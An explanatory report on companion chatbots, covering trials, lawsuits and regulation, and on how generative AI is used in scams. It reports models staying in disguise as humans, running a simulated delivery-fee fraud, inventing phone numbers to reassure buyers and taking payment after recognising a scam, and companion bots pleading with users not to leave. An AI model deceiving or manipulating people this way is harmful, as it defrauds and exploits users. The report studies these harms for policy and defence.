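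Knowing that the bot was artificial did not protect users from guilt, a sense of obligation or grief. This matters because companies and their defenders often point out that users know they are talking to software. De Freitas's explanation is that when a bot acts hurt or needy, as some do when a user says goodbye, it appeals to people's urge to look after others as well as their need for comfort. A user may then keep talking out of duty to a character that cannot be harmed.

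Posts on Reddit cannot show how common any of this is, because people who are worried or have quit have more reason to write about their use than casual users do. Researchers also cannot easily check a writer's age or history. But several of these writers describe, without a researcher's prompting, what scales of problematic use try to measure, such as loss of control and neglect of other activities. The trials of adults provide no comparable information about teenagers.

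### How small averages and grave cases can both be real

The average effect of a companion bot can be close to zero even if the bot seriously harms a minority of its users. Suppose a bot lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by a full standard deviation, which is a large drop, and doesn't affect anyone else. The average effect is −0.02 standard deviations, well inside the range that Kirk and colleagues could not rule out. On a service with 20 million users, the number Character.AI once reported, 2% is 400,000 people.

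Kirk and colleagues found a mild version of this in their own data. They sorted participants by whether their liking for the AI and their sadness at parting rose or fell over the month. In 23% of participants, sadness increased while liking declined, which the researchers treat as a possible early sign of dependency. They then calculated a measure from epidemiology, the number needed to harm:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

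About 4 more people in every 100 showed the pattern with warm versions than with cold ones, or one more in every 23. Among people who had a warm version and also discussed their emotions, as users of companion apps usually do, the increase was about 9 in every 100, or one in 11. These people were not clinically addicted, and the classification rests on trends in a few ratings. Still, although the trial found no average effect on emotional health, it found a clear difference in who became attached.

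Suicide is too rare for any trial to measure how a companion bot affects it. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users of a service would die by suicide in a year without it. Among 20 million users, that is 2,000 deaths the service did not cause, so a user's suicide is not in itself evidence against the service. If the service raised the risk by 5%, 100 more users would die each year, but a trial would need about 64 million people in each group to detect the increase reliably. It would need to be about as large to detect a 5% decrease, which would mean 100 fewer deaths a year.

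The trials also left out the people who appear to be at greatest risk. They enrolled adults, most of whom had not sought out a companion, and had them talk to one for 5 to 15 minutes a day. Character.AI's users once averaged as much as 93 minutes a day, and the two teenagers in the lawsuits were 14 and 16. Kirk and colleagues also monitored participants' welfare throughout, so a participant in crisis would have had help that an ordinary user might not. According to *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the research, dependence and the displacement of human contact have been documented in some groups of users but not yet measured across the whole population.

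Researchers could study this the way they study other rare harms, by comparing young people who had attempted suicide with others of the same age, sex and mental health history, and checking which of them had used chatbots heavily in the months before. They would need chat logs from the companies and health records from hospitals, with the consent of the patients or their families. The evidence would be weaker than a trial's, because heavy users might differ from others in ways the records do not capture, but it could show whether the cases in the lawsuits are part of a wider pattern.

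## What have courts and lawmakers done about companion bots?

Moen's review of court dockets, *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026), found that no court had held a chatbot company liable for a user's death or injury as of 25 October 2026. Families settled the best-known cases against Character.AI before trial, and a larger group of suits against OpenAI is at an early stage. American state legislatures have moved faster than the courts. Most of their new laws require companion bots to remind users that they are talking to software and to respond to talk of suicide, but few restrict the features that keep people talking.

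### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In October 2024, Sewell Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, in a federal court in Florida. She also sued Google, its parent company Alphabet, and the two founders of Character Technologies. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, deceptive trade practices and product liability.

Under product liability law, the maker of a defective product can be liable even if nobody proves that it was careless. A plaintiff can argue that the design was unsafe, for example because the app did not check users' ages, or that the company failed to warn users and parents of a danger. The plaintiff must still prove that the defect or missing warning contributed to the harm, which is hard when the harm is a suicide.

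The defendants replied that the app was not a product and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech barred every claim. Google added that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that investing in a company and selling it services did not make Google responsible for that company's actions.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, but dismissed Alphabet and the claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects, such as the alleged lack of age checks and reporting tools, but not for claims about ideas or expression. She accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech, but wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the bot's output was speech.

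Some of the most troubling features of companion bots involve both expression and design. A bot's plea for a user to stay is text, which looks like expression, but it is also the result of a design choice if the company trained the model to favour replies that prolong conversations.

The case ended before any court had to settle the matter. The parties announced an agreement in January 2026, and Garcia dropped her suit for good on 15 October. Three other family suits against the company ended the same month. Moen reports that one plaintiff described a "global settlement" with numerous claimants, which a California probate court had approved in July. The docket in Garcia's case does not include the terms. No jury heard the evidence on whether the bot contributed to the death, and Conway's early ruling does not bind other judges.

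State governments have sued Character.AI too. Kentucky's suit, filed in January 2026, alleges that bots encouraged users to starve and harm themselves (Oberoi, 2026, *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*). Oberoi could not get the bots to repeat this behaviour in October, after the company had added safety measures, but one reporter's test is weak evidence. Pennsylvania's medical board sued in May over a bot named Emilie that presented itself as a doctor of psychiatry. In a case about practising medicine without a licence, the state generally does not have to prove that a patient was harmed.

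### Who gets the chat logs?

Character.AI's chief executive blamed the company's bankruptcy partly on "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", CBS News reported. In November 2026 the attorneys general of 41 states and Washington, D.C. asked the bankruptcy court to protect users' data in the sale of the business, according to Giella (2026), in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They said the company held the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The first bidder for the app and its data was a newly formed firm called Smirks and Pangs Acquisition. The judge made Character.AI reveal that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, was behind the bidder, as Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026).

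Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, up from an opening bid of $10 million. It plans to keep the service running and will not receive the accounts or data of users under 18, according to the company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The court has set a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. Excluding minors meets part of the states' objection, but it depends on the company knowing which users are minors. If a 15-year-old signed up with a false birth date, their chats would presumably go to the buyer with the adults' chats.

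### The suits against OpenAI

In February 2026 a California court began coordinating twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT is unreasonably dangerous and that it reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. By July there were about two dozen such suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers told the judge there could be 50 or more, according to Swift (2026), in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. One recent suit concerns a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father spoke to KQED for *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026).

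OpenAI has set out its defences most clearly in a case that doesn't involve companionship. The widow of a man killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman intended and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The widow has also contested OpenAI's reliance on the First Amendment. A ruling on either point could affect the companionship cases, although a company that can read months of a user's suicidal messages has a weaker claim that it knew nothing.

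Eight states filed coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as deception. The states say OpenAI promoted ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they cite ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to build dependence. If the suits reach trial, a court could have to examine the design of a general chatbot much as critics examine companion apps.

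A consumer protection case usually depends on whether the company misled people, so the states may not need to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. This makes their suits easier to win than the families', but a victory would not settle whether ChatGPT caused the deaths. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. In August it introduced a version for teenagers, and the states' allegations may all predate it, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Common Sense Media, the non-profit whose testers had posed as teenagers on companion apps, said in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

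### State laws

Legislators in 34 US states introduced around 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and governors had signed 16 of them by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). New York and California had passed the first such laws in 2025. Connecticut, Colorado, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Oregon and Washington then based proposals on California's law, SB 243.

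The table compares the two early laws with one of two stricter bills that Virginia's legislature considered in 2026 and set aside for study.

| | New York | California (SB 243) | Virginia bill, not passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling users the bot is software | At the start, then every three hours | When a reasonable person could be misled | Always visible, plus a pop-up every 30 minutes |
| Self-harm | Reasonable efforts to detect and address it | A protocol to prevent harmful replies and refer users to crisis services | Crisis messages, and an attempt to notify emergency services within 24 hours |
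| Minors | No separate rules | No sexually explicit material, and a break reminder every three hours | No separate rules |
| Emotional dependence | Nothing | Nothing | Systems to identify and reduce it |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users, for at least $1,000 per violation | Attorney general and injured users |

California's right to sue could matter a good deal, because attorneys general have few staff and many other consumer cases to pursue. But the legislature weakened the bill before passing it. Several advocacy groups withdrew their support after industry representatives won changes such as exemptions for smart speakers and video games. JCOTS warns that the long lists of exemptions in such laws could leave mainstream chatbots uncovered, and that no technical agency exists to define "reasonable efforts".

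The commission also thinks it would be a mistake to regulate companion bots separately, because the risks come from the language model and features such as flattery and prolonged conversation, which general chatbots also have. The suits against OpenAI support that view.

### Washington

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require age verification for all other users. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously, according to *Teens are Relying on AI for Emotional Support. Policymakers Must Respond* (Figueroa, 2026). The KIDS Act, which the House has passed, would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, offer minors crisis resources and remind them to take a break after three hours.

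A third bill, the SAFE BOTs Act, contains similar reminders and would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect minors' mental health. It would also stop states from passing laws on the same subjects, so it could remove protections years before the study's results came out. A Trump administration executive order already discourages burdensome state AI laws but exempts child safety. JCOTS says this is why several states concentrated on minors.

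In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, ordered Character.AI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test companion bots and limit harm to children. The orders do not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### Italy, the EU, Australia and China

Italy used data protection law against the companion bot Replika before any American state had a law on companion bots. In February 2023, its data protection authority ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and the lack of age checks. In 2025 it fined the company €5 million.

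The EU's AI Act requires chatbots to tell people they are talking to a machine unless this is obvious, as it usually is with a companion bot. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Pleading with a user not to leave is arguably manipulative. But the farewell experiments followed people for only a few minutes after a goodbye, so a regulator would need evidence of the effects of such replies over months.

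In Australia, industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to keep children away from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm, and to check ages where necessary. The country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025 she sent legal notices to four companion companies, including the makers of Character.AI and Nomi, asking how they protected children.

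In December 2025, China's internet regulator published the most detailed proposal on companion bot design. The draft rules would bar companies from designing bots to create dependence or replace human contact. They call for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and for a person to take over when a user threatens suicide. Bots would also have to let users leave easily and stop promptly when asked.

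### Do the rules reach the harmful features?

Reminders that a bot is software address a misunderstanding that few users have. Figueroa, who interviews teenagers about AI, says most of them already know this, and the teenagers who wrote on Reddit about their companions still felt guilt and grief. A notice is more useful when a bot claims to be a person or a psychiatrist, as Emilie allegedly did.

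The three-hour interval is also too long to cover most use. Even at the company's peak, Character.AI's users averaged at most about 90 minutes a day, and people in the trial of warm and cold chatbots became attached after much shorter sessions.

Rules on self-harm are better aimed, because encouraging a suicidal user is the worst thing these products are known to have done. Nomi's maker declined to add stricter controls after one of its bots did this, which suggests that some companies will not act unless the law requires it. Regulators could test compliance by sending bots scripted crisis messages. The scripts should include long conversations and role-play, because a bot that responds properly to a plain statement may respond differently when the user says the same thing in character.

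Fewer laws deal with the techniques that bring people back. Some states limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design for minors, and JCOTS recommends that every user be able to leave a chat or delete an account without obstruction. Fixed features are fairly easy to regulate because inspectors can check them quickly. For example, a law could ban paid random card draws or require a single switch for all notifications.

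Generated replies are much harder to regulate with a rule. A ban on guilt and pleading would have missed the promise of one more thing, which kept people in the chat longest, and a ban on any question after a goodbye would also stop a bot from asking whether the user is safe. Regulators could instead judge a company by its results over many conversations, as the audit of farewells did. They could send each app 200 scripted goodbyes and set a maximum share of replies that try to delay the user. Flourish's score of zero shows that a low limit is achievable, though an app built around possessive characters would need an exception for adults who choose them.

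The Virginia bill's duty to detect emotional dependence comes closest to addressing the harm that researchers have measured, but it is also the most intrusive. Researchers have not agreed on a threshold for dependence on a chatbot, and a company could look for it only by analysing intimate conversations.

### Keeping minors out

Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18 in November 2025, after several weeks of daily limits that started at two hours. The company called these steps "extraordinary" and more conservative than its peers'. Minors could still use other features, so the 2.1 million accounts that the attorneys general counted a year later do not show that the ban failed.

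Nobody has published good evidence on whether the ban helped the teenagers it affected. The service had lost many users by the time it filed for bankruptcy, but the published totals cover all ages and do not show where those users went. Some may have moved to a general chatbot or to any of the hundreds of other companion apps, and others may have spent the time with friends. Researchers could learn more by comparing users who were just under 18 on the day of the ban with those who had just turned 18. The two groups should be alike in most other ways, so a difference in their loneliness or sleep some months later could reasonably be attributed to the ban.

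Any age limit also needs a way to tell who is a minor. Users can easily lie about their birth date, estimating age from behaviour produces errors, and checking identity documents deters adults who want to keep their use private. For example, an estimator might catch 90% of minors and wrongly flag 5% of adults. Applied to 21 million accounts, 2.1 million of them held by minors, it would miss 210,000 minors and flag 945,000 adults. Those adults would make up a third of everyone flagged and would have to prove their age.

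JCOTS warns that age checks could lead companies to collect more data about minors. Character.AI's bankruptcy lends that concern some support, since a company can later offer the data it has stored for sale. A law could reduce the risk by requiring companies to delete proof of age after checking it.

### Free speech and lonely users

Judge Conway left open whether a bot's output is speech, and users' right to hear it may prove the stronger defence. American courts have previously upheld a right to receive contentious material. As of August 2026, JCOTS thought it too early to say whether anyone would challenge the new chatbot laws on these grounds. It advises legislators to regulate design, not content, but some of its own suggestions blur the distinction. For example, it suggests that a chatbot's default version should avoid personal pronouns and emulated empathy, which would regulate the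 words the bot uses. Limits on notifications or virtual currency would probably be easier to defend.

Figueroa opposes a complete ban on chatbots for teenagers because many use them for support they struggle to find elsewhere. She cites research in which nearly one in five young Americans turned to chatbots for mental health advice. Some of the teenagers she interviewed had used AI to understand a friend's or parent's point of view, which kept arguments from escalating. She would require chatbots to encourage users to seek help from family, friends and professionals.

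The trials suggest that an average adult would lose little without a companion bot. A teenager who has nobody else to talk to could lose more, but no trial has tested that. JCOTS proposes a compromise: romantic and intimate features would be off by default, adults could turn them on through an account, and parents could adjust the settings for their children. This would preserve most of the support, but a teenager who cannot talk to their parents would have to ask them for access.

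## What does generative AI do at each step of a scam?

Scammers can use much the same software as companion companies, but their targets think they have met a person. In the scams that researchers and AI companies have examined, generative AI mostly writes and translates messages. It also generates faces, voices and documents. Some criminals have begun to let software hold the early conversations by itself, but a human scammer still usually takes the money.

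In most scams, the scammer finds targets, makes contact, builds trust and then asks for money. A fraudulent email compresses these steps into a few lines, while romance-baiting spreads them over weeks or months.

### Finding targets and making contact

A scammer can send everybody the same message, or study each target and write something that person will believe. Studying targets works better but takes time, and language models reduce that time. For *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), researchers built software that searched the web for the email addresses of staff at a German university, summarised what it found about each person and wrote each a matching email. It found public information about 4,010 of the 7,741 employees. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen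 and colleagues, 2026), a similar tool built accurate profiles in 88% of cases.

Real operations combine AI with ordinary advertising. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam, very probably run from Cambodia, that targeted young Indonesian men. The scammers used ChatGPT to write promotions for a fake dating agency and paid to show them to people interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men to Telegram, where scammers and software continued the conversations. The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each target in a final payment, which they called the "kill". OpenAI thinks the targeted advertising was a key reason people responded.

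Investment scams often begin with a video in which a celebrity or politician appears to recommend a trading platform. Voice cloning and video generators let scammers make such a video in any language without the person's involvement. In the experiments on realistic video, viewers identified only about 60% of AI clips as AI-generated, but those clips showed ordinary scenes. Viewers may do better when they know the face well, or worse if they want the offer to be true.

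### Do AI phishing emails work better?

Phishing messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Czybik and colleagues tested four kinds of phishing email as part of a university's security training.

| Email | Delivered | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 (4.1%) |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 (3.7%) |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 (10.4%) |
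| Personalised by a phishing researcher | 99 | 24 (24.2%) |

The paper gives a click rate of 10.0% for the AI-personalised emails because it divides by the number sent, and concludes that personalising emails with AI almost triples the click rate. That is probably an overestimate, because the personalised emails went only to staff with public information online, while most of the generic ones went to staff without any. About 600 staff with public information also got a generic email, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The click rate for the personalised emails was less than double that.

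The researcher's emails were clicked much more often than the AI's but took seven minutes each to write, or about half an hour of expert work per click. The AI emails cost about $150 for the whole batch, or 45 cents per click. A click is only the first step in a theft. The university had warned its staff to expect phishing, which probably lowered the click rates, and had let the emails past its spam filter, which raised them.

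Heiding and colleagues found that 54% of people clicked on emails written entirely by AI, the same share as for emails by human experts, compared with 12% in a control group. But the trial had only 101 participants in four groups. With about 25 people per group, each 54% figure has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the AI could have been considerably worse or better than the experts.

Knowing more about a target did not make the AI's emails work better in a study by Czybik and colleagues, which grouped staff by the length of the profile that the software had written about them. Between 12 and 13% of staff with short or medium profiles clicked on the personalised email, compared with about 6% of those with the longest, who may be more aware of phishing. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), however, people were less suspicious of AI emails that seemed more personal or came from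 a more credible sender.

### Building trust in the scam compounds

Romance-baiting depends on trust more than most scams do, and it employs many people to build that trust. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues), a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference, gives the most detailed account of this work. Between 2022 and 2025 the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of which run from compounds that house and control their workers. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers also interviewed five scam victims. They found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample isn't random.

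In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, about 260 people (87%) made first contact with targets or built trust with them. The other 40 or so took the money, laundered it, managed the division or ran its technology. Former workers sketched the division's floor plans, and human resources personnel confirmed the staffing. The paper's abstract presents 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the figure comes from one division, and compounds vary.

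Most of this work is repetitive. Workers send messages pretending to have reached a wrong number, then ask about the target's job, family, daily schedule and investment experience. They drop people who seem poor or sceptical and write to the others every day, often posing as attractive and successful. One survivor played a character who worked in the beauty industry because most men would not ask many questions about it.

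The researchers began asking specifically about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers routinely had it translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history. They also used face-swapping software for short video calls, and one described a shared laptop that let a whole team appear as the same person. Fewer than 35% described newer experiments, such as having a model write the opening messages or help one worker answer several victims at once. None reported software running the whole scam, or even the whole trust-building stage.

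AI can also help scammers fake a group conversation. According to OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), one scam network invited people to WhatsApp groups where about half a dozen accounts were discussing investments. One account played the expert and the others played investors with varying experience and confidence. The scammers had written the whole conversation in advance and translated it from Chinese in a single block.

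### The week-long test

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether AI could build trust as well as a person. They told volunteers that the study was about how people form relationships online and asked them to text two partners on WhatsApp for at least 15 minutes a day for a week. One partner was a person, and the other was software that was built on the language models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and used summaries of earlier days as memory. Both followed the same general plan, which the researchers based on scammers' playbooks, but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

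Of the 22 people who finished, ten (46%) installed the app that the AI recommended and four (18%) installed the one that the person recommended. Participants also trusted the AI more than the person on average (p = 0.007). The difference was clear for emotional trust and the sense of connection, but not statistically significant for reliability or for trust online. Participants sent the AI most of their messages, and one said that it "made me feel heard and understood". De Freitas attributes the short-lived relief that companion bots give to this same feeling.

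The app result could easily be chance. Because the same 22 people dealt with both partners, the strength of the evidence depends on how many installed both apps. If all four who installed the person's app also installed the AI's, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3 times in 100. If nobody installed both, the figure would be about 18 in 100. The apps were also different. The person recommended a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, which some participants may simply have preferred.

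The test also doesn't show that AI is better than an experienced scammer. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues expect real scammers to do better. Ten of the 32 people who began the main study dropped out, and those who stayed had agreed to chat every day, unlike someone who gets an unexpected text from a stranger. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending someone your savings.

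The test is better evidence that software can pass as a friend for a week. Some participants briefly suspected that the AI was not human, but nearly all of them decided that it was. In one conversation it forgot the participant's name, said it was forgetful and continued chatting. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, though hindsight probably helped them.

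### Why moderation filters miss friendly conversations

AI companies train their models to admit that they are AI, and several offer filters that check messages for harmful content. Neither safeguard worked well in this study. The researchers gave three companies' models the instructions for the fake friend, then asked each model whether it was an AI in five different wordings, 20 times per wording. None of the 300 answers disclosed that it was.

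They also ran three filters on AI-written conversations, 250 of each kind, and counted a conversation as flagged if the filter flagged any of its messages.

| Conversation | Meta's Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI's Moderation API | Google's Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance-baiting, before any request for money | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
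| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters checked the messages one at a time, and a message asking whether somebody has eaten lunch looks harmless because it doesn't mention the scam. The request for money usually comes later, often from a different person, so the company whose model wrote the friendly messages may never see it. A tax scam contains threats and urgent demands from the start, and Llama Guard can recognise these. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abuse, so they missed every kind of scam.

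The paper's abstract says that the filters detected 0% of romance-baiting conversations, because the researchers judged every flag in the table's third row to be a mistake. OpenAI's filter, for example, flagged a fond joke about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Each conversation contained hundreds of messages, so the filter had many chances to make such mistakes. A filter strict enough to flag affection would also flag conversations with companion bots and between couples.

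### Can people recognise a cloned voice?

In a family-emergency scam, the caller claims to be a relative who needs money at once. A cloned voice makes the claim more believable, and it does not need to be perfect because people are poor at matching voices. For *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners heard pairs of short recordings of public figures and judged whether both came from the same person. They said yes to 59% of pairs that matched a real recording with a clone of the same speaker, compared with 69% of pairs with two different real recordings of one speaker and 26% of pairs with two different speakers.

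In 78% of those trials, listeners could not name the speaker. A mother knows her son's voice much better, though she may also make allowances for a bad line or crying. Knowing the speaker may help less than people expect. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites a study in which participants correctly recognised a clone of a professor they knew only 37% of the time, while many other studies report accuracy of 60 to 80%. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which listeners mistook clones for the real speaker about 80% of the time and correctly judged whether a voice was AI only about 60% of the time.

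*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 22 participants could tell AI voices from human ones in the openings of scam calls about banks, taxes and prizes. They were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the test used only two AI voices and two human ones, and none was a clone of anybody the participants knew. The two people had recorded scripts with "uh" and "um" written in, so they may have sounded less natural than the software. The result is better evidence that hesitations are a poor sign of a human voice than that people usually do worse than chance.

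In the detection tests, listeners knew that some voices might be artificial. Someone who answers a call that sounds like a frightened relative has no such warning and would probably do worse. But unlike the test listeners, who heard recordings, they can ask a question that only the relative could answer.

### Taking the money

The last step of romance-baiting is the least automated. Once a victim trusts them, workers hand the victim to senior specialists, who introduce a fake investment platform and let the victim make small gains and even withdraw real money. The specialists then press for larger deposits and invent fees when the victim tries to take money out. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that syndicates reserve this step for their most skilled people because a mistake could waste weeks of work.

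Scammers use AI to make many of the fake documents and images they show victims. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, that used ChatGPT to make images of passports, legal notices, share-purchase confirmations and a cryptocurrency trading screen. Some of its members posed as police and told people to pay fines for serious crimes they had not committed. AI-made images may add little to what scammers can already buy, since one worker had heard that a complete fake trading site costs a little over $200.

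Scammers can also target people who have already been scammed. Another Cambodian operation that OpenAI reported in February 2026 invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money lost to scams and charged upfront fees. It used ChatGPT to write in the style of an American lawyer and to make a New York bar association membership card. It also produced confidentiality agreements, which discouraged victims from seeking help elsewhere.

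### Will AI models run a scam when asked?

A specialist's time is too expensive for a fraud that brings in $70, so small frauds gain more from automating the request for money. In November 2026, Squire, a researcher at the security company F-Secure, tested whether current models would run such a fraud (*I Do Intend to Deliver*, 2026). Squire told ten models to play a seller on Facebook Marketplace who gives away patio furniture but charges $70 in advance for delivery. In the real version of this scam, the furniture never arrives. A second copy of the same model played one of four buyers, ranging from trusting to guarded. The buyer paid in advance in 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), usually by the third turn.

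| Model | Conversations ending in payment, of 120 | Payments by the guarded buyer, of 30 | Most common other ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 104 | 15 | Buyer left |
| GLM-5.3 | 102 | 12 | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Kimi K3 | 99 | 19 | Seller refused to take part |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 92 | 3 | Buyer left |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 90 | 0 | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
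| Qwen3.8 | 89 | 1 | Buyer left |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 78 | 0 | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Muse Spark | 58 | 0 | Seller warned the buyer |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 25 | 0 | Seller agreed to payment on delivery |
| Grok 4.7 | 0 | 0 | Seller refused to take part |

The guarded buyer would not send money to a stranger without some sign that they could find the seller again, so several models invented a name or phone number. Kimi gave a made-up number in 16 of these conversations, and the buyer paid every time.

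In 133 conversations, 65 of them with Claude Sonnet, the model took the money even though it had identified the possible scam in its reasoning. In one, Sonnet reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver", although it had no furniture to deliver.

The models' instructions never mentioned a scam or said that the furniture did not exist. Some honest sellers also charge for delivery in advance, so much of the 61% may show only that the models did not suspect a plausible client. The risk remains, because a criminal would also describe the job innocently. Not suspecting the client is a much weaker excuse for inventing a phone number to reassure a worried buyer.

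The 61% does not predict how people would behave. The buyers were models told to want the furniture and be willing to pay for delivery, and they knew they were in a simulation. In *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues ran 18,648 simulated scams between models, and only 4 to 5% succeeded. Their attackers played openly fraudulent roles, and the victims played ordinary users with no particular wish to buy anything. The researchers had to leave out OpenAI's GPT models because they refused at the first message, whereas a newer GPT model took part in all 120 of Squire's conversations. The innocent wording probably explains much of that difference.

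The seller's side of the conversation cost less than half a cent per payment with four of the models, and about 13 cents with Opus. A working scam would also need marketplace accounts that moderators do not remove and a way to move the money, neither of which Squire tested.

### Is it mostly translation and polish?

Most scammers caught using AI have used it to translate and edit text. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that the scam networks it banned that year had mostly added AI to existing schemes and mostly asked it for simple tasks such as translation. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic banned a user who ran a recruitment scam, mainly in Eastern Europe, and used Claude to rewrite clumsy English as a native speaker would write it.

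Criminals' forums also suggest limited use of AI. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) found little successful use of AI products made specially for criminals, and warns that a striking case may show only that somebody tried a new tool. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) analysed 67,976 posts and their comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Members discussed AI mostly in the communities where they exchange knowledge and techniques, and it had barely reached those concerned with forging documents, attacking banks and laundering money. But people who work in compounds have their own managers and training, and may not need to discuss their methods on an English-language forum.

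The AI companies' reports are biased the other way, towards unusual cases. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which includes a network of fake dating apps, states that its cases are the most notable and novel the company found, not typical misuse. An earlier Anthropic report (2025) covered a Telegram bot that helped users write romance scams. The bot had more than 10,000 monthly users, according to *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, but nobody knows how many defrauded anyone. OpenAI estimated from the Poipet scammers' messages that they may have dealt with hundreds of people, but it could not verify the losses the scammers mentioned.

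These companies also see only the accounts they catch on their own services. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several companies' models. Criminals who run an open model on their own computers would not appear in any company's report.

Even when scammers use AI only for translation, it can matter a great deal. One compound worker told Gressel and colleagues that they spoke no English and relied on ChatGPT, which they found much better than Google Translate and could set to different emotional tones. Workers used it to write to people in Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. Without it, some of them could have used older translation software, written to people who shared their language or followed a translated script. AI was therefore not necessary for all of these conversations, but it probably made many of them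 more convincing.

### What automation could mean for trafficked workers

Squire cites a United Nations estimate that hundreds of thousands of trafficked people have had to run online scams. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Managers punish workers who miss their quotas and charge them inflated prices for necessities, which keeps them in debt. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

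Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to replacing these workers, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI. That may no longer be true. Suppose a worker writes 100 messages a day to each of 40 targets. In October 2026 a cheap commercial model cost a tenth of a cent per reply, so it could write the same messages for $4 a day. A syndicate has to house, feed and guard a worker, although it can also collect debts and ransom from them.

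If software takes over the conversations, fewer people may be trafficked to hold them. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation eventually, partly because police raids make compounds harder to run. Automation would also make scams harder to stop, since police would have much less to find without a building full of workers. It could also become worthwhile for scammers to keep talking to people whom they now drop as too poor or too doubtful.

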